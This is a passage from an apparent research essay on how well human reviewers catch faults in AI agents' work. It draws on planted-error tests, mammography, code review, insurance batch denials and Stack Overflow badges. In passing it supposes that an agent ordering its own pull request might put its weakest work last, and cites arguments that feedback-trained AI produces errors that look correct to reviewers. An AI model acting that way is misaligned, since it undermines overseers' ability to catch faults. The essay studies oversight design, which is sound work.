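Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors. Her observed hit rate is 70%, but with so few errors luck plays a large part. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed hit rate, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

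With p = 0.7 and n = 20, this gives (0.796 ± 0.223)/1.192, so her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. A colleague who catches 17 of 20 may be better, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

Narrowing the range to about five percentage points on either side takes some 320 planted errors. If planted errors appeared at the airport's rate, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would see about three of them a day. She would reach 20 in a week and a half of work, but 320 would take more than five months. By then the agent or her skill would probably have changed.

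Buser and colleagues faced the same problem with individual screeners. When the fakes were hard enough, it took about 100 per person before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than luck. For decisions with personal consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 80%, which took 159 to 324 fakes per person, depending on the half-year. More were needed in later periods because scores differ little once nearly everyone is above 90%. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger also recommend pooling data and using a large library of representative threats.

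Planted errors give much better estimates for groups than for individual reviewers. Anthropic's experiment measured its testers' overall hit rate to within about two percentage points, but it gave almost no information about any one tester. An organisation can therefore find out whether a new screen layout works far sooner than it can rank its reviewers.

Interpreting a hit rate also requires a false alarm rate, which the airport couldn't measure. Its system recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, and screeners were right to reject many of them because they contained oversized bottles or other prohibited items. To measure false alarms in reviews of an AI agent's actions, a designer could include some actions that experts have already confirmed to be sound.

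The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation. If the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high, and a larger sample won't correct it. Screeners at the European airport scored higher on the fakes than on covert tests, even with a sample of more than a million fakes.

### Planted errors in AI output

Nobody knows how many real errors reviewers miss, so researchers have begun to plant errors in AI output, much as airports plant test items. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, shows the same problem in an automatic checker. People could judge whether the issues it flagged were real by reading them, but to estimate what it missed, the researchers had to insert 90 mistakes into 15 papers.

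In *EduPanel* (2026), human experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. The same experts would therefore have had almost twice the hit rate on a test made up mostly of large errors as on one made up of small errors.

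About a quarter of the ratings that the experts checked contained a planted error, and they might well catch a smaller share if errors were rarer. They also didn't always act on the errors they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of those where it was right. A test that records only whether reviewers disagreed with the AI would miss whether they then acted on the disagreement.

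*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people working with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a defect with no outward sign. Participants who missed these hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and others had the evidence but misread it. More frequent reminders would probably not have helped them much, because they were already checking. Feedback on a planted defect might have helped if it showed them which check would have revealed the defect.

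The planted errors must also resemble the ones an AI system makes, and it is hard to know whether they do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-generated research is likely to contain errors unlike human ones, and that training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to human judges. If so, the remaining errors will tend to be those reviewers find hardest to see. Planted errors written by people would then overstate the hit rate, as the nearly empty trays did at the airport.

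Omissions deserve particular attention in choosing planted errors, because a set that contains only wrong lines doesn't test whether reviewers notice when something is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all pieces of information that Litvak had deleted. Human reviewers may differ, but a missing safety check in an agent's code is likewise harder to point to than a wrong line.

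Some planted errors turn out not to be errors, or to be too trivial to matter. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a sensible safeguard. Human reviewers compared an original experiment design with a version containing an inserted flaw, without knowing which was which, and chose the sounder one. They then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was real and consequential. Removing planted errors that fail this check before use should make test scores more meaningful and keep reviewers from being marked wrong for correct answers.

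Organisations can check reviewers' scores on planted errors against the real errors found later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record each defect in AI-generated work, what kind of human review the work received, and whether anyone found the defect during review, before release or afterwards. These records include only real errors, so reviewers can't learn to recognise fakes. But they arrive slowly and omit defects that nobody finds. If reviewers catch 90% of planted errors but users keep reporting serious bugs in approved code, the planted errors are probably too easy to spot.

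## Queues, batches and blurred images

Content moderators decide whether posts on a social network break its rules. Their queue keeps refilling, so the designer has to decide which posts they see first and how much of each post the screen shows.

### From a flag to a decision

Suppose someone posts an insulting comment about immigrants under a news story. The comment can enter the review queue because another user reports it, or because a classifier (a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule) gives it a high score. The platform then has to rank the flagged posts, which it might do by classifier score, potential harm, speed of spread or age.

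When the comment reaches the front of the queue, the moderator typically sees it with some of the surrounding conversation. The screen may also show the classifier's label ("hate speech, 87% likely"), highlight the words that triggered it and list the rules the comment might break. She picks a rule and an action, such as removing the comment, leaving it up or passing it to a specialist. The software records both choices, and the platform can use the record to audit her work or retrain the classifier. If no rule on the list fits, she has to pick the nearest one, and the record may be as misleading as the reasons doctors choose when they override drug alerts.

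Ranking posts by score makes violations rarer as the moderator works down the queue, which could lead her to catch a smaller share of them. For example, a queue of 200 flagged posts might contain 40 violations, with 36 in the first hundred posts and four in the second. Suppose the moderator has a d′ of 2 and considers wrongly removing a post as bad as wrongly leaving one up. If she set the best threshold for each half of the queue, using the formula from the first section, she would catch about 76% of the violations in the first half and only 28% of those in the second.

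She makes the fewest mistakes overall that way. But the last four violations were hard for the classifier to recognise, so a careful human reader would be especially useful there. A platform could move some high-scoring posts into the lower part of the queue, as airports mix fake threats into ordinary luggage, although some of the worst posts would then stay up longer.

Labels and highlights can make moderation faster. *HateBuffer* (2025), a paper on protecting moderators from the effects of reading hate speech, cites evidence that explaining why a post breaks the rules can shorten the task. Faster decisions aren't necessarily better, though. A highlight saves the moderator from searching a long post for the offending sentence, but she may stop reading there and miss a threat two paragraphs later, or miss context showing that the poster was quoting an insult to condemn it. A good test of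 highlights would include posts in which the machine has marked the wrong passage.

### Blurred and greyscale images

Moderators may spend their days looking at violent or sexual images, and *HateBuffer* notes that the strain can drive them to quit. Blurring an image or removing its colour may make it less upsetting, but may also hide what the moderator has to judge.

Blurring images or showing them in greyscale seems to reduce moderators' distress. According to *HateBuffer*, one experiment found that moderators responded more positively to images altered in these ways, and their performance didn't suffer. In another, moderators could reveal parts of blurred images as needed, which reduced distress further. A later study of video found that blurring and greyscale left accuracy about the same as with the original videos, and participants thought a cartoon filter made unpleasant videos easier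 to watch.

*Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) warns that blurring often removes information a moderator needs to understand the image, and it also mentions eye strain. Eye strain and extra clicks to reveal an image would presumably slow moderators down, so a filter that leaves accuracy unchanged may still reduce the number of images they can review in a day.

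Average accuracy can also hide a serious loss on a few images. Suppose a moderator judges 90% of images correctly, and blurring then hides the decisive detail in one image out of twenty. If she has to guess on those, her overall accuracy falls only to 88%, a drop that a small experiment would probably miss. But the affected images could include the ones where a mistake matters most, such as a photo in which only a small detail shows that the person is a child.

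*But Who Protects the Moderators?* (2018) proposed an experiment that would mix blurred and unblurred adult images with safe ones and measure accuracy, usability and the participants' comfort. Without the safe images, someone who rejected everything blurry would get a perfect score.

Letting the moderator remove the blur is probably the best compromise, since all the information remains available, but she has to realise that she needs a closer look. If a blurred image resembles an ordinary beach photo, she has little reason to reveal it, just as a developer who sees `python3 setup.py` has little reason to open the script.

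*HateBuffer* applies the same idea to text by modifying hateful comments before moderators read them. This seems riskier than removing colour from a photo, because the exact wording is often the evidence. If the software turns a threat into an insult, the moderator may apply the rules correctly to the milder version and reach the wrong decision about the original.

### Three practices called batching

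People use "batching" to mean at least three different practices. A developer might set aside an hour to review an agent's changes one by one, or she might approve fifty changes with a single click. The agent might also save up its permission requests and send them together every half-hour.

A long review session may tire the developer, but it may also help her settle on a consistent standard. The single click lets her skip the reading. Saving up requests means fewer interruptions for her, but the agent has to wait and she has to make several decisions at once.

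### Long sittings with mammograms

The best evidence on long sittings comes from breast screening. In England, two experts read each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 40. If readers become less vigilant during a batch, and both go through it in the same order, they will both be at their worst for the same women. If one starts from the other end, at least one of them should be fairly fresh for every case.

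Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether two readers find more cancers when they read a batch in opposite orders, so that one is fresh for the cases the other reads when tired. In a randomised trial with 360 readers and nearly 1.2 million women, the screening software assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. They also disagreed about equally often in both groups, although opposite orders should have produced more disagreements if fresh readers were catching what tired ones missed.

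The trial was large enough to make this a fairly convincing negative result. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had hoped to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a gain that large. One weakness is that at 30 of the 46 centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision. Another is that the median batch had only 35 women, which takes 20 to 40 minutes to read at the usual speeds, hardly longer than the first part of Mackworth's watch.

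Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied longer sittings in a later analysis of the trial's data, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. Readers examined mammograms from as many as 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. The share of cancers they caught did not measurably change. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th woman, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

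The readers sped up and raised fewer false alarms without missing noticeably more cancers. According to the analysis, this happened because their threshold for recalling women rose, not because they got better at telling who had cancer. Readers begin a session by recalling women with very slight signs, few of whom have cancer, so they can become a little stricter and miss almost no additional cancers. After a break they recall women more readily again, and after a night's rest more readily still.

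These comparisons are observational, but the trial's design helps rule out the objection that easier cases came later. When the two readers worked in opposite directions, both became faster and recalled fewer women as they went along. A harder problem is that readers chose their own breaks. Someone who felt her attention slipping could stop, so the results don't show that a manager could safely require everyone to read 200 cases in a row. The 2024 analysis also cites an airport study in which screeners who could take a break when they wanted and work for up to an hour caught as many simulated threats as those on the usual 20-minute shifts.

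In Norway, long sittings did seem to cost some detection. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. After adjustment for the time of day and the day of the week, their estimates are:

| Position in the sitting | Cancers caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% |
| 150th | 85.9% | 4.1% |
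| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% |

d′ is about 2.8 in every row, so the Norwegian radiologists apparently didn't get worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. They became less willing to mark a mammogram as suspicious, as in England, but here they also missed more cancers. At the 150th position, they raised about 11 fewer false alarms per 1,000 readings than at the 10th and caught about 0.3 fewer cancers, or one fewer for every 37 false alarms avoided. The study left out cancers that both radiologists had overlooked, so the other radiologist had caught every cancer it counted as missed.

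The Norwegian data also contain something like the sorted moderation queue. Radiologists caught 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three mammograms of a sitting, compared with 3.8 after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues suspect that coworkers sometimes pointed out worrying cases for the radiologist to read first, which left fewer cancers among the rest. Radiologists caught 93% of the cancers in the first three positions and 84% of those after the 66th. Part of that gap may come from the tip-offs, so the adjusted estimates exclude the first three positions.

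Reading in batches can also help. Backmann and colleagues cite two studies in which reading without interruption lowered the recall rate and left the cancer detection rate unchanged. The safe length of a sitting seems to depend on the material. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six laboratory studies of radiologists. According to Backmann and colleagues, detection fell over sittings of 100 chest X-rays, 60 bone X-rays or 100 chest CT scans, but not over 27 to 50 mammograms.

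### The last file in a code review

A radiologist makes a separate decision about each woman, but a code reviewer gives one verdict on a pull request that may change dozens of files. GitHub lists those files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether file order affects which defects reviewers catch. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five files, two of which contained a planted defect. One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at one membership level, and the other was a missing line that made the program charge British customers the wrong shipping cost. About half the participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the rest saw those two files in the opposite positions.

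34 of 56 people (61%) found the defect in the discount file when it came first, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The figures for the shipping defect were 52% and 43%, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

Fregnan and colleagues therefore report an effect of file position for one defect but not the other. However, everyone saw one defect in the first file and the other in the last, so the results for both defects can be combined. Among the people who found exactly one defect, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. File position may well have also affected whether people found the shipping defect, but to a smaller degree.

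Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters said the position of the defects hadn't influenced them. The experiment excluded people who made no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the review, so it may understate how much worse hurried reviewers do on the last file.

It is less clear how many bugs this causes in real projects. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and found that 56.7% of files in first position later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in 30th. The difference is small, and position may not be the cause. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a 30th position, and Rahman and colleagues found that very large pull requests had more later bugs anyway. A file's name is also related to its contents, so files that come late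 in the alphabet may differ from those that come early.

The size of a pull request has a clearer effect on attention. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, the odds for a file in a ten-file pull request are about half those for a file in a two-file pull request.

However, files that received more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, perhaps because reviewers comment most on complicated files, which also tend to break. Later bugs were least common in pull requests with around ten files, rather than in the smallest ones. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may not give the reviewer enough context. Another possible explanation is that developers make many tiny changes to files that already cause trouble.

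These results favour splitting up very large reviews, but not into the smallest possible pieces. They also suggest putting the riskiest files first. In an earlier survey by the same group, only 10.2% of 1,355 developers considered alphabetical order best, and many preferred to see related files together. An agent could propose an order for its own pull request, but it might put its weakest work last, so letting separate software choose would be safer.

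### Fifty denials in ten seconds

A reviewer may only skim the last files in a long pull request, and if she can process a batch with one click, she doesn't have to open the files at all. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated a well-documented case of this at the American health insurer Cigna.

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment. According to former employees, the software sent mismatched claims to one of the company's doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of the doctors said.

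Internal documents show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Reviewing them for just one minute each would have taken her about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary, and a second company doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

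Even a skilled doctor can't notice anything in a file she never opens. But nobody has published the share of PxDx denials that were wrong, so the case doesn't show what share of errors the doctors caught. Appeals wouldn't reveal how many denials were wrong either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. ProPublica reported, in a story on a congressional inquiry, that about 80% of appealed denials of requests for approval before treatment were overturned under Cigna's Medicare plans, but that is a different process from PxDx.

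Cigna disputes this account and told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. Cigna's public statement (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to clinicians for relatively low-cost procedures. The company also says that no patient goes without care because of the review, since it takes place after treatment. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, it adds that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial and that neither AI nor an algorithm powers the process. What the software is called matters little for interface design if the former employees are right that it proposed the denials and doctors confirmed them by signing.

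Policyholders sued Cigna in California in 2023, and the case is still unresolved. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, including claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he relied on Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care was needed. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained and both sides were still taking testimony, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed a deadline of October 29, 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class, and the trial was already scheduled for November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

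One-click batches are also a problem when the reviewer can only accept or reject the whole batch. If 1% of an agent's actions are faulty and the interface groups them in fifties, about 39% of the batches contain at least one fault. A reviewer who spots one has to hold up about 49 sound actions to stop it, which gives her a strong reason to let it through. Letting her remove a single item and approve the rest avoids this, although she still has to find the faulty item.

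### Batching an agent's requests

A reviewer can't catch a fault in an action she hasn't looked at, so the case against one-click approval of unread actions doesn't depend on any experiment. Such approval is closer to automatic approval than to review, though it may be acceptable for actions that are easy to undo.

In large reviews, people found fewer defects in the last file than in the first. The same could well happen with an agent's list of fifty proposed actions. Showing the riskiest actions first should help, provided whatever ranks them can recognise the risk.

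The evidence on long sittings is mixed. In mammography they reduced false alarms, with little or no loss of detection over the first hour or so. But Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command much less often when it came after 50 or more prompts than when it came early. The English mammogram readers had specialist training, read at least 5,000 cases a year and regularly checked their results against their peers'. They also saw the evidence itself, whereas a permission prompt may show only a command whose effects aren't apparent. The mammography results are therefore poor grounds for assuming that developers can approve 200 commands in a row as safely as radiologists can read 200 mammograms.

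The studies of mammograms, code and insurance claims don't test what happens when an agent delivers its requests in batches. Batching could help. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would be interrupted ten times instead of 100 if the prompts came in groups of ten, and she could compare related actions side by side. If 1% of requests were faulty, about one group in ten would contain a fault. Reviewers might then search more carefully, if they respond to how often a screen contains a fault rather than how often a single request does. But they would also have ten times as much to search on each screen, and the last request might get the least attention.

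Delay also works only when the agent can carry on without an answer. If an agent needs permission to install a program before it can run the tests, it can't collect both requests and wait. The experimental filesystem described earlier solves this for changes to files, but not for irreversible actions.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether holding requests and showing them in groups improves review. Researchers could give developers the same requests singly or in groups of ten, plant a few dangerous ones at different positions, and record how many dangerous and how many harmless requests the developers refuse. Adding a one-click "approve all" button to some of the groups would show whether any benefit of grouping remains when developers can approve a whole group without reading it.

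## Points, badges and speed targets

A reviewer who earns a point for every request she handles has a good reason to press "approve all". Gamification, the use of game elements in work, can add such rewards to a review screen. Points count what the reviewer has done, and badges mark totals, such as 1,000 reviews. A progress bar shows how close she is to the next badge, a streak counts the consecutive days she has worked, and a leaderboard ranks her against her colleagues.

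These features may make dull work more appealing, but they don't make faults easier to see. Their effect on missed errors depends mostly on whether they reward reviewers for making decisions, agreeing with other people or finding faults.

### When approving everything pays best

Suppose each decision earns one point, and a request takes a minute to read properly but five seconds to approve unread. A careful reviewer earns 60 points an hour, while someone who approves everything unread earns 720.

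Now suppose that 3% of the requests are planted test errors, and reviewers lose 40 points for each one they approve. The person who approves everything lets through about 22 of them an hour and finishes with −144 points. The careful reviewer, who, like the example reviewer in the first section, catches 84% of faults, loses about 12 points and finishes with 48.

A smaller penalty might not be enough. At 20 points, approving everything still earns 288 points an hour, compared with 54 for careful reading. Let B be the number of requests an hour that someone can approve unread, C the number she can read carefully, t the share of requests that are planted errors, and m the share of planted errors she misses when reading carefully. Reading pays better only if

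penalty > (B − C) / (t × (B − m × C))

which is about 31 points here.

Even if the penalty for approving a planted error is large, a reviewer can avoid it by refusing every request without reading it. To prevent this, the designer can add requests that are known to be sound, again 3% of the total, and deduct 40 points for each one the reviewer refuses.

| Points earned per hour | No penalty | Penalty for approving planted errors | Penalties for both mistakes |
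|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything unread | 720 | −144 | −144 |
| Refuse everything unread | 720 | 720 | −144 |
| Read each request | 60 | 48 | 37 |

### Badges for reviewing on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has rewarded volunteers for reviewing since 2011. Users with fewer than 2,000 reputation points can suggest edits to other people's posts, and more experienced users review these suggestions in a queue. In general, two approvals apply an edit and two rejections discard it. Other queues contain newcomers' posts and questions that somebody wants to close.

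Stack Overflow's *A Bevy of New Badges* (2011) lists a badge for approving or rejecting 100 suggested edits. Three months later, *Improved Reviewing* (2011) announced a review page that tracked people's progress towards badges, and explained that "janitorial work can be boring". The company reported a very noticeable increase in editing and a reasonable increase in voting, but didn't report whether people were making better decisions.

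Users soon complained about "robo-reviewers", people who clicked through the queues without reading. According to user9517, a moderator on the sister site Server Fault, even blatant spam was getting through on Stack Overflow. In October 2012 the network raised the number of votes needed to settle a suggested edit from two to three on Stack Overflow and from one to two elsewhere.

In the comments on that answer, preserved in *Timeline for Users with editing privileges can no longer approve edits* (2012), another moderator recalled that people had looked at about 90% of edits for less than five seconds before approving them. This is one person's recollection, and some edits, such as a corrected typo, take only a few seconds to judge. The share of reviewers who were careless could also be much lower than 90%, because careless reviewers get through more edits. At the speeds in the payoff example,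 a careless reviewer makes 12 decisions in the time a careful one makes one. If everyone spent the same amount of time reviewing, about four careless reviewers in ten would account for 90% of the decisions.

Extra votes have limited benefit for the same reason, since the fastest reviewers will tend to cast them. Capping each reviewer's daily reviews would probably help more, because it would stop careless reviewers from casting so many of the votes.

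It is less clear that badges caused the problem. One commenter suspected that people were approving quickly to earn them, and another proposed removing them. Shog9, a moderator, replied that complaints about sloppy approvals were older than both the badges and the new review format. Shog9 presumably meant the newer badges, since the one for 100 suggested edits was more than a year old. Badges may have made an existing habit worse, but it's impossible to tell from the comments how much.

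Most edits suggested on Stack Overflow are acceptable, so careless approval is hard to spot from the results. In *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*, Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.9 million suggestions made up to May 2023. Reviewers accepted 84% of them, so someone who approved everything would have matched the final outcome just as often. The researchers also read 690 rejected edits and judged about a quarter of them incorrect or harmful, equivalent to about 4% of all suggestions. Many of the others made only trivial changes to formatting.

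### Do badges change what people do?

Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, in *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, modelled a user who has a preferred mix of activities but will depart from it to earn a badge. In simplified form, the value of the user's position is

U(a) = V(a) + θ × (expected U after the next action) − |x − p|²

Here a is the user's record of actions so far, V(a) is the value of the badges that record has earned, and θ is the probability that the user stays on the site for another action. The user's preferred mix of activities is p and the mix they choose is x, so the last term is the penalty for doing things the user would rather not do. The model predicts that as people get closer to earning a badge, they will do more of whatever it counts.

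Anderson and colleagues found this pattern among Stack Overflow users who earned badges for casting 300 votes, or 600 votes on questions. Voting rose in the weeks before users earned a badge and fell back almost immediately afterwards. Users also voted less on answers as they approached the badge for voting on questions. Neither the model nor the badges account for how well people do the counted action, so a reviewer who is ten reviews short of a badge can earn it fastest by submitting those reviews without reading the material.

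Hoernle (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, used a different statistical model and concluded that most Stack Overflow users are indifferent to badges. Part of the apparent speed-up before a badge may be an illusion. Someone who doesn't care about badges might repeatedly cast one vote a day for nine days and 31 on the tenth. More than three-quarters of her votes fall on the busy days, so her 600th vote probably will too, and she will seem to have sped up to reach it. But random bursts should raise activity about as much after the badge as before it, so the sudden drop that Anderson and colleagues found suggests that some people were chasing the badge. Where two votes settle an edit, even a minority of such reviewers can cause many wrong decisions.

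Neither study measured quality. *How Do Users Revise Answers on Technical Q&A Websites?* (Wang, Chen and Hassan, 2018) came closer by examining 3.9 million revisions to answers on a site that gives badges for the number of answers revised. According to the summary in *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025), users made far more revisions on days when they earned a badge, and other people were more likely to undo those revisions. The extra revisions were mostly small changes to text or formatting rather than corrections to code. These users were editing rather than reviewing, but the reward was similar, and it seems to have led to more contributions that were easier to make and slightly worse.

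### Testing whether reviewers read

Stack Overflow responded to robo-reviewers by mixing posts with known answers into its review queues, which it calls review audits. Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, says some people had been approving everything regardless of quality. In several queues, an audit shows either a very bad post that the site has already deleted or a good one with many upvotes, so anyone who approves everything or rejects everything risks failing an audit. For suggested edits, the software inserts random words that may look useful at first glance but make no sense. It also hides clues such as a post's real vote count.

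A reviewer who passes an audit gets a short thank-you message, and one who fails gets a warning. Repeated failures can lead to a suspension from reviewing for a few days or longer. A passed audit counts towards badges, and a failed one leaves the reviewer's progress unchanged. In terms of the payoff example, a failure deducts no points, so the threat of suspension has to be nearly the only deterrent to careless reviewing.

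These audits mainly test whether someone is reading. A reviewer who rejects a sentence full of random words might still approve a plausible edit that breaks a piece of code. Stack Exchange acknowledges this limit and argues that easy audits are useful because they let honest reviewers through. In *Timeline for Why are review audits so slow?*, users pointed out in 2014 that audits took noticeably longer to load, so a robo-reviewer could pass audits by clicking quickly until there was a delay and reading only that item.

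The audits also annoyed some conscientious reviewers. The software chooses most audits based on earlier votes, so the "right" answer is sometimes only what previous users thought. Several people complained that they had failed for disagreeing with a bad decision. Others failed because they opened the "close" menu to see why colleagues wanted to close a question, and the software counted this as a decision. One commenter stopped reviewing because the failure messages felt like an insult to a volunteer.

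It's hard to say how well the audits worked, because only moderators and employees can see the full results. A fair test would have to measure whether reviewers made better decisions on ordinary posts, including whether they stopped rejecting good ones.

Users also suggested changing the reward. apaul, in *First Post / Late Answer Robo-Review Solutions*, objected to giving badges to people who had clicked "No Action Needed" 250 or 1,000 times, and proposed counting only reviews in which the person voted, edited, commented or flagged. This would remove the reward for clicking "No Action Needed", but would give people a reason to interfere with posts that were fine. apaul also wanted the software to alert moderators when someone gave the same response many times in a row. That would produce many false alarms in the suggested-edit queue, because if 84% of edits deserve approval, even a perfect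 reviewer has about an 18% chance of approving any given ten in a row.

When Stack Exchange (2021) redesigned its review queues, it replaced the action buttons with a menu and a separate "submit" button, partly to make robo-reviewing slower. It also removed the badge progress bar from the review page. But the same update let people earn the 1,000-review badge repeatedly instead of once per queue, which rewards them for doing more reviews even though the new menu discourages hurrying. The added pause may not help much by itself, since people who slowed down in the visual search experiments described earlier still missed rare targets.

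### More fun, but not necessarily more accurate

Laboratory researchers have added points, stories and cartoon graphics to tests of attention. The go/no-go task is a typical test, in which a person responds quickly to most items but must not respond to a particular kind. Lumsden, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of gamelike features and test location on cognitive test performance*, noted that researchers often assumed a more engaging task would produce better data but had hardly tested this. Their experiment therefore measured enjoyment separately from the task data.

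Adding game elements to a task doesn't guarantee that people will enjoy it more. *Measuring the Reliability of a Gamified Stroop Task* cites a review in which only 25 of 74 studies of gamified attention tasks reported any evaluation of the gameplay. Where researchers measured enjoyment, the results were mixed, although in one study people enjoyed the game version more and felt more absorbed in it. *Effective Gamification of the Stop-Signal Task* describes the effects on behaviour as mixed too, and warns that game elements can change performance in unintended ways.

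These tests also measure quick reactions rather than performance on long watches for rare events, so they are weak evidence about a drone supervisor in the third hour of a watch. In the four-hour drone experiment, participants were often distracted despite a prize for the best performer. But every participant was offered the prize, so they might have been even more distracted without it.

### Quotas and accuracy scores for moderators

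Targets can affect paid content moderators' wages or jobs. In 2022, two former moderators sued TikTok and its owner, ByteDance. They alleged that moderators had to judge each video within 25 seconds and be right more than 80% of the time, with pay tied to performance, according to WVTF's *Former TikTok moderators sue over emotional toll of extremely disturbing videos* (2022). They also alleged that moderators often watched several videos at once to meet their quotas.

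Other moderators have described similar pressure. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2025) interviewed 13 current and former moderators in Turkey who worked on TikTok content for the contractor Telus, and reported that they faced strict accuracy targets. In Britain, a moderator alleged in court filings that TikTok had given her targets "impossible to meet", according to Fortune's *TikTok sued by U.K. content moderator over toxic workplace culture* (2024). TikTok denied all her allegations.

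An 80% accuracy target may not prevent rushing. If one video in ten breaks a rule, a moderator who approves every video unwatched is 90% accurate and misses every violation. If the hit rate and the false alarm rate had separate targets, her hit rate of zero would reveal the problem immediately.

Who decides what counts as accurate also matters. The *Young et al v. ByteDance Inc. et al amended complaint* alleges that moderators had to flag videos exactly as TikTok's own moderators and managers would. This standard can make decisions more consistent, but it rewards a moderator for predicting what her managers think, even when they are wrong.

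Agreement with fellow reviewers can be an even worse standard for awarding points. Only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused the dangerous command. If testers had earned a point for agreeing with a randomly chosen colleague, one who recognised the danger would have had about a 14% chance of earning the point by refusing the command and an 86% chance by approving it.

The lawsuits and interviews are evidence about working conditions, and much of that evidence is contested. They don't show how many violations moderators missed, so they can't establish how much the quotas reduced detection. But a moderator with a 25-second limit can't watch all of a two-minute video at normal speed, and could easily miss a violation near the end.

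### Points for verified drone strikes

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme awards points to military units for verified hits. On December 4, 2026, the Defence Ministry announced that short-range air defence units would earn five times the usual points for hitting jet-powered drones rather than older piston-engined ones (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*). The programme mainly concerns people who operate weapons, not people who review a machine's decisions. But it is a useful contrast to Stack Overflow's badges because units earn points for results that somebody else has checked.

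Units upload video of their strikes to DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield software. Specialists at Brave1, a government-backed defence technology programme, verify the video. Averre (2026) reports in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* that the ministry counted 257,264 drone hits in October, up from about 105,800 in January. A hit means the drone struck its target but did not necessarily destroy it.

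The October total comes to about 8,300 hits a day. If a specialist spent one minute reviewing each, the work would take 138 hours a day, or about 17 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Averre doesn't report how long the reviews take or how often they are wrong. If managers judged the specialists by the number of videos they cleared, the specialists would have the same incentive to rush as Stack Overflow's volunteers.

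### Rewards for checking AI

Direct evidence on AI oversight is missing. None of these studies gave points, badges or leaderboard rankings to people approving an AI agent's actions and measured how many faulty actions they caught and how many sound ones they stopped. The closest experiments used financial incentives instead.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right. The bonus didn't raise their overall accuracy, with or without AI help. Perhaps they were already trying hard, or perhaps they lacked the information to do better. But the paper cites earlier work in which higher pay for performance made people less likely to over-rely on an AI.

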